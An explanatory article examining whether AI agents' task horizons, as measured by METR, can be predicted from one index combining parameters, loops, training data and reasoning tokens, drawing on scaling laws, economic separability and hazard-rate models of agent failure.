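# Task horizon, parameters, recurrence and chain-of-thought length: can one measure of compute cover them all?

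## Task horizon, parameters, loops and reasoning tokens

The task horizon of an AI system is the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. More exactly, it is the task length at which a statistical fit predicts a given probability of success, 50% unless otherwise stated. The measure applies to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and look things up, and that work through many steps before handing in a result. In 2019 the best language models could complete tasks that take a programmer seconds, while the best public models of late 2026 can complete some that take several working days.

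Over those years, developers built models with more parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) and trained them on more text. They also taught models to write out long stretches of reasoning before answering. In research systems, they looped a model's internal state through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. All of these changes require more arithmetic, which is easy to add up. Perhaps task horizon depends only on some measure of total compute, to which parameters, loops and reasoning length all contribute. If so, a forecaster could track the total and ignore how developers divide it. No published study appears to vary all three inputs together and measure task horizon, so any answer has to be pieced together from narrower experiments.

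### How METR measures task horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) assembles 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, when the person has to infer the conversion rules, takes 56 minutes. Writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

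METR got most of those times by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. Their more than 800 attempts totalled 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that suits quantities spread over very different scales. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no human time.

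The agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight runs each, and a scoring program marked every run as a success or a failure. For each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a probability of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β is the slope, and each doubling of t divides the odds of success by e^β. In METR's 2025 follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the average slope on the original tasks is roughly 0.6, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8.

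The same curve gives a horizon at any other success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which the curve reaches where β · log₂(h/t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If β is 0.6, t is about a fifth of h. Kwa and colleagues did find 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and the two grew at nearly the same rate. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore finish about 80% of two-hour tasks.

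METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. A ten-hour horizon is often misread as meaning that the agent works alone for ten hours, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a 50% horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

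METR's human task times come from professionals who had about as much context for each task as a new hire or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues tried issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the people who maintained it, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR also caps the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and the time that an agent may use on a run. It checks afterwards whether the cap was high enough, because the horizon depends on the budget.

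### The trend since 2019

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. Its o3, released in April 2025, reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240). This is the seven-month doubling that METR first reported in March 2025. o3 already lay above the line, which suggested that growth had sped up.

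The next large revision supported the hint. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks and found that task horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023, and every 89 days for those released since 2024. The old suite had given 165 and 109 days. Some of the difference came from the choice of tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed.

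Measurements at the top of the scale were also becoming less reliable. The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, the METR researcher Cotra (2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it considered any figure above 16 hours unreliable on that suite.

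METR responded with a set of new, harder tasks. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that task horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. At that pace a horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the old seven-month pace. The new doubling time, about 110 days, falls between January's two estimates. Growth since 2023 has clearly outpaced the original trend, but these figures alone do not show that it was still accelerating in 2026.

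The doubling time in METR's time horizon trend seems more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) propagated the uncertainty in human completion times through to the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between one person and another would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that could not be tested with the data.

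METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and fits the shape of the relation to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The resulting curve predicted held-out results better than METR's. Difficulty barely rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and stays close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A given increase in computation will seem to lengthen the horizon a great deal within the flat range and less beyond it, because of the tasks rather than how the developer used the computation.

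### Other domains and real work

A model's time horizon depends on the kind of task as well as on the model. METR's 2025 domain study applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, often with rougher estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and programming were all between 50 and somewhat over 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where an agent operates a computer through its screen or a web browser, though they grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew far more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

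On the screen tasks, a model's horizon can depend on a skill as narrow as clicking accurately. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A model limited by inaccurate clicking may gain little from longer reasoning. The horizon measure also fails in some domains. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of half an hour to an hour. Extrapolating that decline would put its 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes, mostly because a question about a long video need not be hard.

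The gap between benchmarks and ordinary company work is harder to measure, and people disagree about how to interpret it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model for its users.

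In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) converts OpenAI's and Google's internal results into task horizons and compares them with METR-style estimates for the same models, all at 80% success. The METR-style estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam puts the horizon of the best model available on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times longer than Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

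These ratios should be read cautiously. METR's figure of 26.7 hours is extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Its closeness to METR's measured 27 hours is a coincidence. The ratios also depend on the 80% success threshold. OpenAI's agents had a success rate near 50% on tasks of two to four hours, which suggests a gap of roughly tenfold at 50% success. Naam's critics also say that some company tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of a company's tasks were beyond any agent, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

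Even so, the direction of the gap agrees with other evidence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But they reportedly rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" it for models a year earlier. Anyone using a formula to convert compute into task horizon would therefore have to specify the tasks it covers.

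### Parameters, training tokens, loops and chains of thought

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the model passes an internal state, a list of some thousands of numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the state by large tables of numbers and passes the result on. The entries in those tables are the parameters, and their count, N, is called the model's size. After the last layer, the model turns the state into a prediction of the next token.

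Training sets the parameters. The model reads a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The number of tokens it reads is D. A developer with more computation available can raise N, D or both.

An ordinary model sends the state through each layer once per token. A looped, or recurrent, model sends it through one block of layers r times before producing the token, where r is the model's recurrence. Looping makes the calculation deeper without adding parameters, so storing them takes no more of a chip's memory.

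Chain of thought adds computation between tokens, because the model writes intermediate reasoning as text and each token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it. Within a loop, the model can carry forward its whole internal state, which is thousands of numbers, but the loop ends when the model outputs the token. A chain of thought can continue until it reaches the token budget, which is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt, counting input, reasoning and output together. It also leaves a record that people can read. An agent's chain of thought is mixed with other material, such as files it has opened and the output of commands it has run.

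### Counting the operations

Take a single parameter and a single token. The model multiplies one number in its state by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum: two operations. Producing one token with N parameters therefore costs about 2N. (Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token. For them, N in these formulas is the number in use.)

Training costs more per token, because the algorithm must also work out how to change each parameter. It goes back through the layers and performs two calculations of about 2N each: one finds how the error depends on the state at each layer, and the other finds how it depends on the parameters. Together with the forward pass that makes 6N per token, and over D tokens:

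training compute ≈ 6ND

A model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens would thus need about 4.8 × 10²² operations. A looped model's repeated passes add operations during training too, unless its developers cut the backward calculation short. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from the outcome, adds the operations needed to generate all the attempts.

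For a run of the finished model, split the parameters into those it uses once per token, N_once, and those in the looped block, N_rec. If the run processes T tokens:

inference compute ≈ 2(N_once + r × N_rec) × T, plus attention

Without loops, r is 1 and the model again uses 2N operations per token, before counting attention. Attention is the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens, and it needs a separate term because the compute it takes depends on the number of those tokens. Suppose the state holds d numbers and the context, meaning all the text so far, holds n tokens. In each layer, the model compares the new token with n stored entries, which takes 2dn operations, and then computes a weighted sum of n more, which takes another 2dn. The total is 4dn operations per layer, and a looped layer counts again on each pass. The formula assumes that the system stores its results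 for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them at every step.

A hypothetical model has 40 layers of about 200 million parameters each and a state of 4,096 numbers. It uses 5 of the layers once and loops the other 35 four times, so N_once is 1 billion and N_rec is 7 billion. The table gives the number of operations, in trillions, that the model needs to process 10,000 tokens, and how that number changes when one input doubles.

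| Run | Parameter operations | Attention | Total | Relative to the first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 4 loops, 10,000 tokens | 580 | 119 | 699 | 1.00 |
| Twice the layers | 1,160 | 238 | 1,398 | 2.00 |
| Twice the loops | 1,140 | 233 | 1,373 | 1.97 |
| Twice the tokens | 1,160 | 475 | 1,635 | 2.34 |

Doubling the parameters, the loops or the reasoning tokens roughly doubles the compute. The increase is slightly less than double for loops, because the layers outside the looped block still run only once, and more than double for tokens, because later tokens attend to more context. A single index would require all three changes to extend the task horizon by the same amount, and this calculation doesn't show whether they would.

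The overshoot grows with the length of the run. In this model, attention takes as many operations per token as all the parameters do once the context reaches about 24,000 tokens. A run of 100,000 tokens, ten times as long as the first, would take about 25 times the operations. Agents on long tasks can easily fill contexts of that size, and many developers now reduce the computation by having some layers attend to only a limited stretch of the earlier text.

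## When several inputs can be treated as one quantity

A total of operations helps a forecaster only if systems with equal totals have equal task horizons. Some other way of combining the inputs might work where simple addition fails. Write H for a system's task horizon, N for its parameters, r for its loops, D for its training data and T for the tokens it uses on a run. A single index Z is one number, computed from those inputs, such that

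H = F(Z), with Z = Z(N, r, D, T)

for every mixture of the inputs, where F is an increasing function. If a large model that answers briefly and a small model that reasons at length have the same Z, they must have the same horizon.

Taken literally, this definition is too easy to meet, because anyone who had measured H for every possible mixture could use H itself as the index. An index is useful only if its formula is simple enough to learn from a few measurements and then apply to untried mixtures, or if the same formula also works on other sets of tasks.

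### Four claims about compute

Someone who treats AI progress as a matter of "compute" could mean any of four things, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

1. Parameters, loops and tokens share a unit, the arithmetic operation.
2. Developers can trade one input for another and keep the same prediction loss.
3. They can trade one input for another and keep the same task horizon on one set of tasks.
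4. The same exchange rates hold on every set of tasks.

The inputs share a unit because of how the formulas count them, so we can conclude little from it about whether one input can replace another. Bricks and glass can both be measured in kilograms, but a builder can't replace a window with an equal weight of bricks.

Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained looped and ordinary models that performed the same number of layer computations per token. With equal training compute, the looped models had higher loss. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched the loss of an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with 1 billion. Loops could therefore be converted into an equivalent number of parameters by comparing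 models at equal loss, but not by counting operations alone.

Researchers can't use prediction loss to convert chain-of-thought length into an equivalent amount of another input, such as parameters. They usually measure the loss on ordinary text, where the model writes no reasoning of its own, so the number of reasoning tokens doesn't affect it.

Even for loops and parameters, the exchange rate measured at equal loss may be wrong for tasks. Schwethelm and colleagues report that, in earlier comparisons at equal training compute, looped models consistently do worse than ordinary ones on loss and on tests of factual knowledge but match or beat them on tests of reasoning. For tasks that mostly need reasoning, a loop is probably worth more parameters than the equal-loss rate implies.

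The much shorter horizons that METR found on screen tasks don't rule out using one set of exchange rates for all tasks, because each set of tasks can have its own function F that converts the same Z into a longer or shorter horizon. But every F is increasing, so a system with a higher Z must do at least as well on every set of tasks. If a looped model does worse than an ordinary one on factual questions but better on reasoning, no single index can cover both kinds of task.

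### Separability

Economists met the same problem when they tried to treat a factory's many machines as one quantity called capital. Wassily Leontief (1947), in *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships*, worked out when this is legitimate, and Brown (1980), in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, sets out the result. Suppose output y depends on labour x₀ and on two kinds of machine, x₁ and x₂. One number g can stand for both kinds of machine,

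y = f(x₀, x₁, x₂) = F(x₀, g(x₁, x₂)),

exactly when the rate at which one kind of machine replaces the other, at constant output, does not depend on the amount of labour. In symbols, the ratio of their marginal contributions must not change with x₀:

∂/∂x₀ [(∂f/∂x₁) / (∂f/∂x₂)] = 0

Economists call this condition weak separability. In Brown's example, a firm with ten units of labour can make 100 units of output with machines in a ratio of either three to one or two to three. When the firm doubles its labour, both combinations yield 200, so they are still equivalent, as the condition requires. If one had yielded 200 and the other 230, no single measure of capital could have been right at both levels of labour.

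The economist Robert Solow expected the condition to hold only rarely. For example, the number of trucks that can replace a bulldozer probably depends on the number of workers. But Solow also described a two-stage case in which the condition holds. Two kinds of generator produce electricity, and the rest of the factory uses only the electricity. Generating capacity then serves as an index of both kinds of generator, however the other inputs change.

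Parameters and loops might resemble the generators, affecting an agent's work only by making each token it writes more useful. If so, one number could stand for both, and the exchange rate between them would be the same for short and long chains of thought. But if long reasoning can do the job of extra loops, a loop will be worth fewer parameters when the token budget is large, and one number can't stand for both. For an index that combines all the inputs, the task takes the place of labour in the test, so the exchange rates between inputs must stay the same when the task changes.

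Published formulas for loss often build separability in. Schwethelm and colleagues use

L = E + A · N_eff^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

where L is the loss and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. N_eff, the effective parameters, depends on parameters and loops alone. The training data D sit in a separate term, so the formula gives the same exchange rate between loops and parameters however much text the model reads. The formula fitted all 116 of their training runs closely, which supports the assumption within the range they tried. But the exchange rate moved when they changed the training method or the connections between loops, so it belongs to a recipe and not to looping in general.

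Sparsity, the extent to which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, also changes the rate. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) studied looped models that send each token to a few of many "expert" sub-networks. A token may go to different experts on each pass through the loop, and so use new parameters. Looping added more effective parameters in sparser models, and the gains continued over more passes. A formula based only on the number of loops and the parameters active on each token would therefore be inaccurate for these models. Chen and colleagues included sparsity in their formula, which again gives a single number but requires measuring one more input.

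The separability condition doesn't require a constant exchange rate. The tenth loop can be worth far fewer parameters than the second, as long as a formula captures the decline. It can even allow for a hard ceiling. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, Chen and colleagues propose

N_eff = N + κ₁ · N_loop · (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/κ₂))

where N_loop is the number of parameters in the loop, κ₁ sets the ceiling and κ₂ sets how quickly the gains run out. With one pass, the last term is zero and N_eff is just N. With many passes, N_eff approaches N + κ₁ · N_loop. Suppose κ₁ were 1 and a model looped all of its 8 billion parameters. It could never be worth more than 16 billion, so no amount of looping would match an ordinary model of 20 billion trained on the same data. The developer has run out of room to substitute, but every combination of parameters and loops still has one value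 of N_eff.

### The sideways-shift test

In the simplest kind of index, the inputs multiply. Let Z = q × T, where q is a number that sums up a model, including its parameters, loops and training, and T is the number of tokens it uses. A model with twice the q then needs half the tokens to do equally well. Since log Z = log q + log T, a graph of success against the logarithm of tokens should show the same curve for every model, shifted left for models with higher q. A review of capability metrics from METR notes that if new models only shifted the curve left, one efficiency number would be enough to describe a model's ability.

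Suppose three models attempt the same set of one-hour tasks under different token budgets, with these success rates. The numbers are invented.

| Token budget | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| 40,000 | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 160,000 | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| 640,000 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 2,560,000 | 70% | 75% | 85% |

Models A and B pass the test. B reaches 25%, 45%, 60% and 70% with a quarter of the tokens A needs, so a token from B is worth four from A. If B has twice as many parameters as A, each of its tokens takes about twice as many operations but is worth four times as much. The two models then fit Z = N² × T, while the operation count follows N × T, so models can pass the test even when raw operations are the wrong index.

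Tokens from models A and C can't be treated as one quantity, because no single multiplier converts one model's tokens into the other's. C needs as many tokens as A to reach 10%, a quarter as many to reach 45%, and a sixteenth as many to reach 70%.

A failed shift rules out multiplication, but some other formula for Z might still work. The curves of B and C are a deeper problem because they cross. B is ahead at 10,000 tokens, the two are level at 40,000, and C is ahead at 160,000. If parameters, loops and training combined into a single measure of model quality, q, the model with the higher q would do at least as well at every budget. So no formula for q can correctly rank B and C at every budget, and any comparison between them has to specify the budget.

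The test supports a formula for task horizon only if it also holds for tasks of other lengths. If each of B's tokens were worth four of A's on one-hour tasks but ten on ten-hour tasks, the multiplier would depend on task length. The curves also have to rise within the range tested, because two curves that are both flat at 0% or both flat at 100% line up under any shift.

There is reason to doubt that real agents will pass. METR's review suggests that newer models gain disproportionately at high spending and reach some scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any level of spending. Curves that level off at different heights can't be shifted copies of each other. Treating a stronger model as a weaker one with more tokens also requires the same kind of assumption as adding up the capital of different firms. Brown reports Frank Fisher's result that, under constant returns to scale,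 this adding up works only if one firm's capital is equivalent to a fixed multiple of another's. Brown considers this highly restrictive, since it would mean treating a classroom's sound equipment as, say, three times its number of desks.

### Candidates for the index

Counting raw operations gives two totals, one for training and one for each run, and their sum is a poor single measure because the training total is so much larger. For a model without loops that has 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, training takes about 300 million times as many operations as a run of 10,000 tokens, leaving out attention. Doubling the length of the model's reasoning would barely change the sum, so an index based on it would imply that reasoning length hardly matters. The training total also doesn't show how the developer divided those operations between model size and amount of text. A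 model ten times larger, trained on a tenth of the text, would have the same total but in general a different loss.

Effective parameters account for the fact that looping through the same layers again helps a model less than adding new ones. But researchers define them by comparing models that reach the same loss after training on the same data, so the measure leaves out the amount of data, all reasoning at run time, and any skill that loss tracks poorly.

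Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) write task horizon as H = F(A × C), where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for algorithmic progress. They initially assume only that F is smooth. The product A × C is a multiplicative index like the one in the toy example, with training compute in place of tokens. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2's loss, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

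A multiplier measured at GPT-2's level may not hold at a higher one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares small transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The transformers needed 7.9 times less training compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so the sideways-shift test fails. The test roughly holds between early and modern transformers, whose losses fell at nearly the same rate as compute grew. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws the same distinction for benchmark scores. If better algorithms shift the line of capability against log compute, their benefit is the same at every scale, but if they make the line steeper, developers with more compute gain more.

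Whitfill and colleagues also leave inference compute out of C. By their definition, a model has the same effective compute whether its users allow it ten thousand tokens or ten million. An index for task horizon would need another term for the token budget, or an assumption that budgets grow in step with training.

Another approach is to count serial steps, the operations that must wait for earlier results. In the looped model described earlier, each token passes through 145 layers in turn, counting repeats, so writing 10,000 tokens takes 1.45 million layer steps in sequence. This count puts loops and written reasoning on the same scale, which a count of total operations does only approximately. But it leaves out the width of the layers, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and the same number of layers would get the same score, although it can store much less knowledge. The count also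 leaves out parallel attempts at a task, even when one of them succeeds where a single attempt would have failed.

A dollar figure can include costs that a count of operations leaves out. METR's review notes that spending should ideally include all costs, such as the cost of running an experiment when an agent needs one to test an idea. A dollar figure can also combine the price of a large model with that of a long chain of thought. But prices depend on hardware, competition and the seller's profit margin as well as on computation, so a price cut can halve the cost of a run without changing what the agent can do.

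## How a lower error rate per step becomes a longer task horizon

Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size and training to its performance, mostly predict loss. A forecaster can't tell from a drop in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 how much longer the model's tasks can get. Forecasters usually connect the two through an error rate per step. More compute lowers the loss, a lower loss means fewer mistakes, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes completes more steps before one ruins its work.

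### The constant-hazard formula

Suppose a task consists of n steps and the agent has to get every one right. At each step it has the same chance, e, of making a mistake from which it can't recover, whatever happened before. It gets through one step with probability 1 − e, through two with (1 − e)², and through all n with

P(success) = (1 − e)^n

To find the horizon at success rate q, set this equal to q and take logarithms, which gives n · ln(1 − e) = ln(q). So

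H_q = ln(q) / ln(1 − e) ≈ ln(1/q) / e

The approximation works because ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small. Statisticians who study how long things last call e a hazard rate, and here it is constant. The table gives the horizon in steps for three error rates.

| Error rate per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 11 | less than 1 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
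| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

Halving e from 2% to 1% doubles the horizon at every success rate, although accuracy on a single step rises only from 98% to 99%. Each further doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy. An agent has to raise its accuracy per step from 91.7% to 95.8%, 97.9% and 98.9% to extend its 50% horizon from 8 steps to 16, 32 and 64. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress can therefore appear to slow on benchmarks of short questions while task horizons grow exponentially.

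### From compute to error rate

If e falls as a power of compute, e = a × C^(−γ), then

H_q ≈ (ln(1/q) / a) × C^γ

and the horizon rises as the same power of compute. The exponent γ is the elasticity. If it were 0.5, quadrupling the compute would double the horizon. And if developers doubled their compute every d months, the horizon would double every d/γ months, which is exponential growth of the kind METR observes.

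In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) derive such a power law from the loss. They subtract the part of the loss that no model could remove. The remainder, L, is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces the right token. The probability of producing T right tokens in a row is then exp(−L × T), so the error rate for the whole answer is about L × T when that product is small. Halving this error rate means halving L, which takes roughly 90 times the training compute with the exponents of the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula for loss.

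If longer horizons required that much compute, METR's trend would be infeasible, because doubling the horizon every seven months would take more than 2,000-fold growth in training compute each year. If error rates per step do explain the trend, they must have fallen much faster than this derivation allows, perhaps because of better algorithms, practice on similar tasks, longer reasoning or better recovery from mistakes. The derivation also treats every token but the expected one as a failure, which is unusually strict because a programmer can write the same program in many ways.

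The gap between two developers can shrink in accuracy but grow in task horizon, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and a horizon has no ceiling. For example, a rich developer's model might fail on 0.1% of steps and a poorer developer's on 1%. If those rates fall to 0.001% and 0.1% over some years, the gap in accuracy shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.1, while the gap in 50% horizons grows from about 620 steps to more than 68,000. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with a ceiling, the gap eventually closes even if one developer's compute keeps growing faster than the other's.

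For a single index, it makes no difference which of the two a forecaster uses, since under the constant-hazard formula each determines the other.

### Half-lives in METR's data

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the formula to METR's original results, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a half-life of ten hours has about a 0.12% chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work, no matter how much of the task it has already done. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to get both days right.

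Ord judged that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, though it has one adjustable number per agent instead of two. The curve also accounts for the 50% and 80% horizons growing at the same pace, since halving the hazard rate doubles both.

But the formula also implies that the 50% horizon should be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4. Ord attributed the difference to noise, but METR's estimates on its enlarged task suite make that explanation less plausible.

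| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 10 min | 6.0 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |

Noise should have pushed some of these ratios below 3.1, but all seven are above it. Agents do worse than the formula predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better than it predicts on longer ones.

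In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. The evidence was a reanalysis of METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the task's length, s sets the scale, and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The reanalysis put k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and at about 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 6.6 between the 50% and 80% horizons, close to the middle of the table.

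A single index may still be possible. Ord notes that k has hardly changed as models improved, and that nearly all the progress has come from changes in s. If k is the same for every model, s alone determines the horizon at every success rate, so an index would only have to predict s.

Forecasts for very reliable work depend heavily on which curve is used. The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon from the Weibull is only a twentieth as long as the one from the logistic. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

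### Falling hazards or mixed tasks

The hazard can fall over the course of a task even if agents don't become more dependable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with an error rate of 5%, and that both rates stay constant throughout each task. The average success rate drops to 80% after 9 or 10 steps and to 50% after about 56, nearly six times as many. Almost all the failures on short tasks come from the hard kind. Once tasks are long enough that agents fail nearly all the hard ones, the average declines slowly because further failures come mostly from the easy ones.

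Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curve alone can fail to show whether hazards are constant or rise within a task. When the 50% horizon on METR's logistic curve is at least four times the 80% horizon, as it is for nearly every model in the table, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce the curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards.

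Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the hazard is constant. If it is, the chance that two runs of a 50-step task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a 100-step task of the same kind succeeds. If the single-run success rate drops to that level on tasks shorter than 100 steps, the hazard rises within tasks. If it drops to that level only on tasks longer than 100 steps, the hazard falls.

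When Zhao applied this test to METR's enlarged suite, the median model's rates matched at about 1.6 times the length, which points to rising hazards. On just the tasks that METR had timed people doing, the figure was about 1.7, and no leading model's result ruled out a constant hazard. None of the main analyses found clear evidence of a falling hazard. But the test assumes that long and short tasks are equally hard per minute of human work.

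### A few hard steps, or subtasks not yet learned

METR's results also show how much tasks of similar length differ. If every task near an agent's 50% horizon were a chain of equally risky steps, six runs of one task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. But GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Zhao, citing Nguyen and Fithian, reports that across all of METR's data, the runs in 83% of sets all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

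A few hard steps could produce this pattern. When each step has its own error rate, the chance of success is roughly exp(−(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n)), and one large term can dominate the sum. A task with 99 trivial steps and one that the agent gets right half the time has a success rate of 50%, and the rate stays the same if the task is cut to ten steps that include the hard one. This could explain the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, because a 30-minute task may contain no more hard steps than a two-minute one. With a constant hazard per minute, the longer task would accumulate 15 times as much risk.

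METR's choice of tasks makes it even less likely that the steps are equal. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could easily divide them up. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

In a rival interpretation, a "step" is a subtask that the model either has or hasn't learned, and e is the share of subtasks it hasn't learned. If a model has learned 98% of them, and tasks draw their subtasks at random, it can complete about half of the tasks that have 34 subtasks. The formula is the same as before, but because failures aren't random slips, a model that fails a task once should fail it every time.

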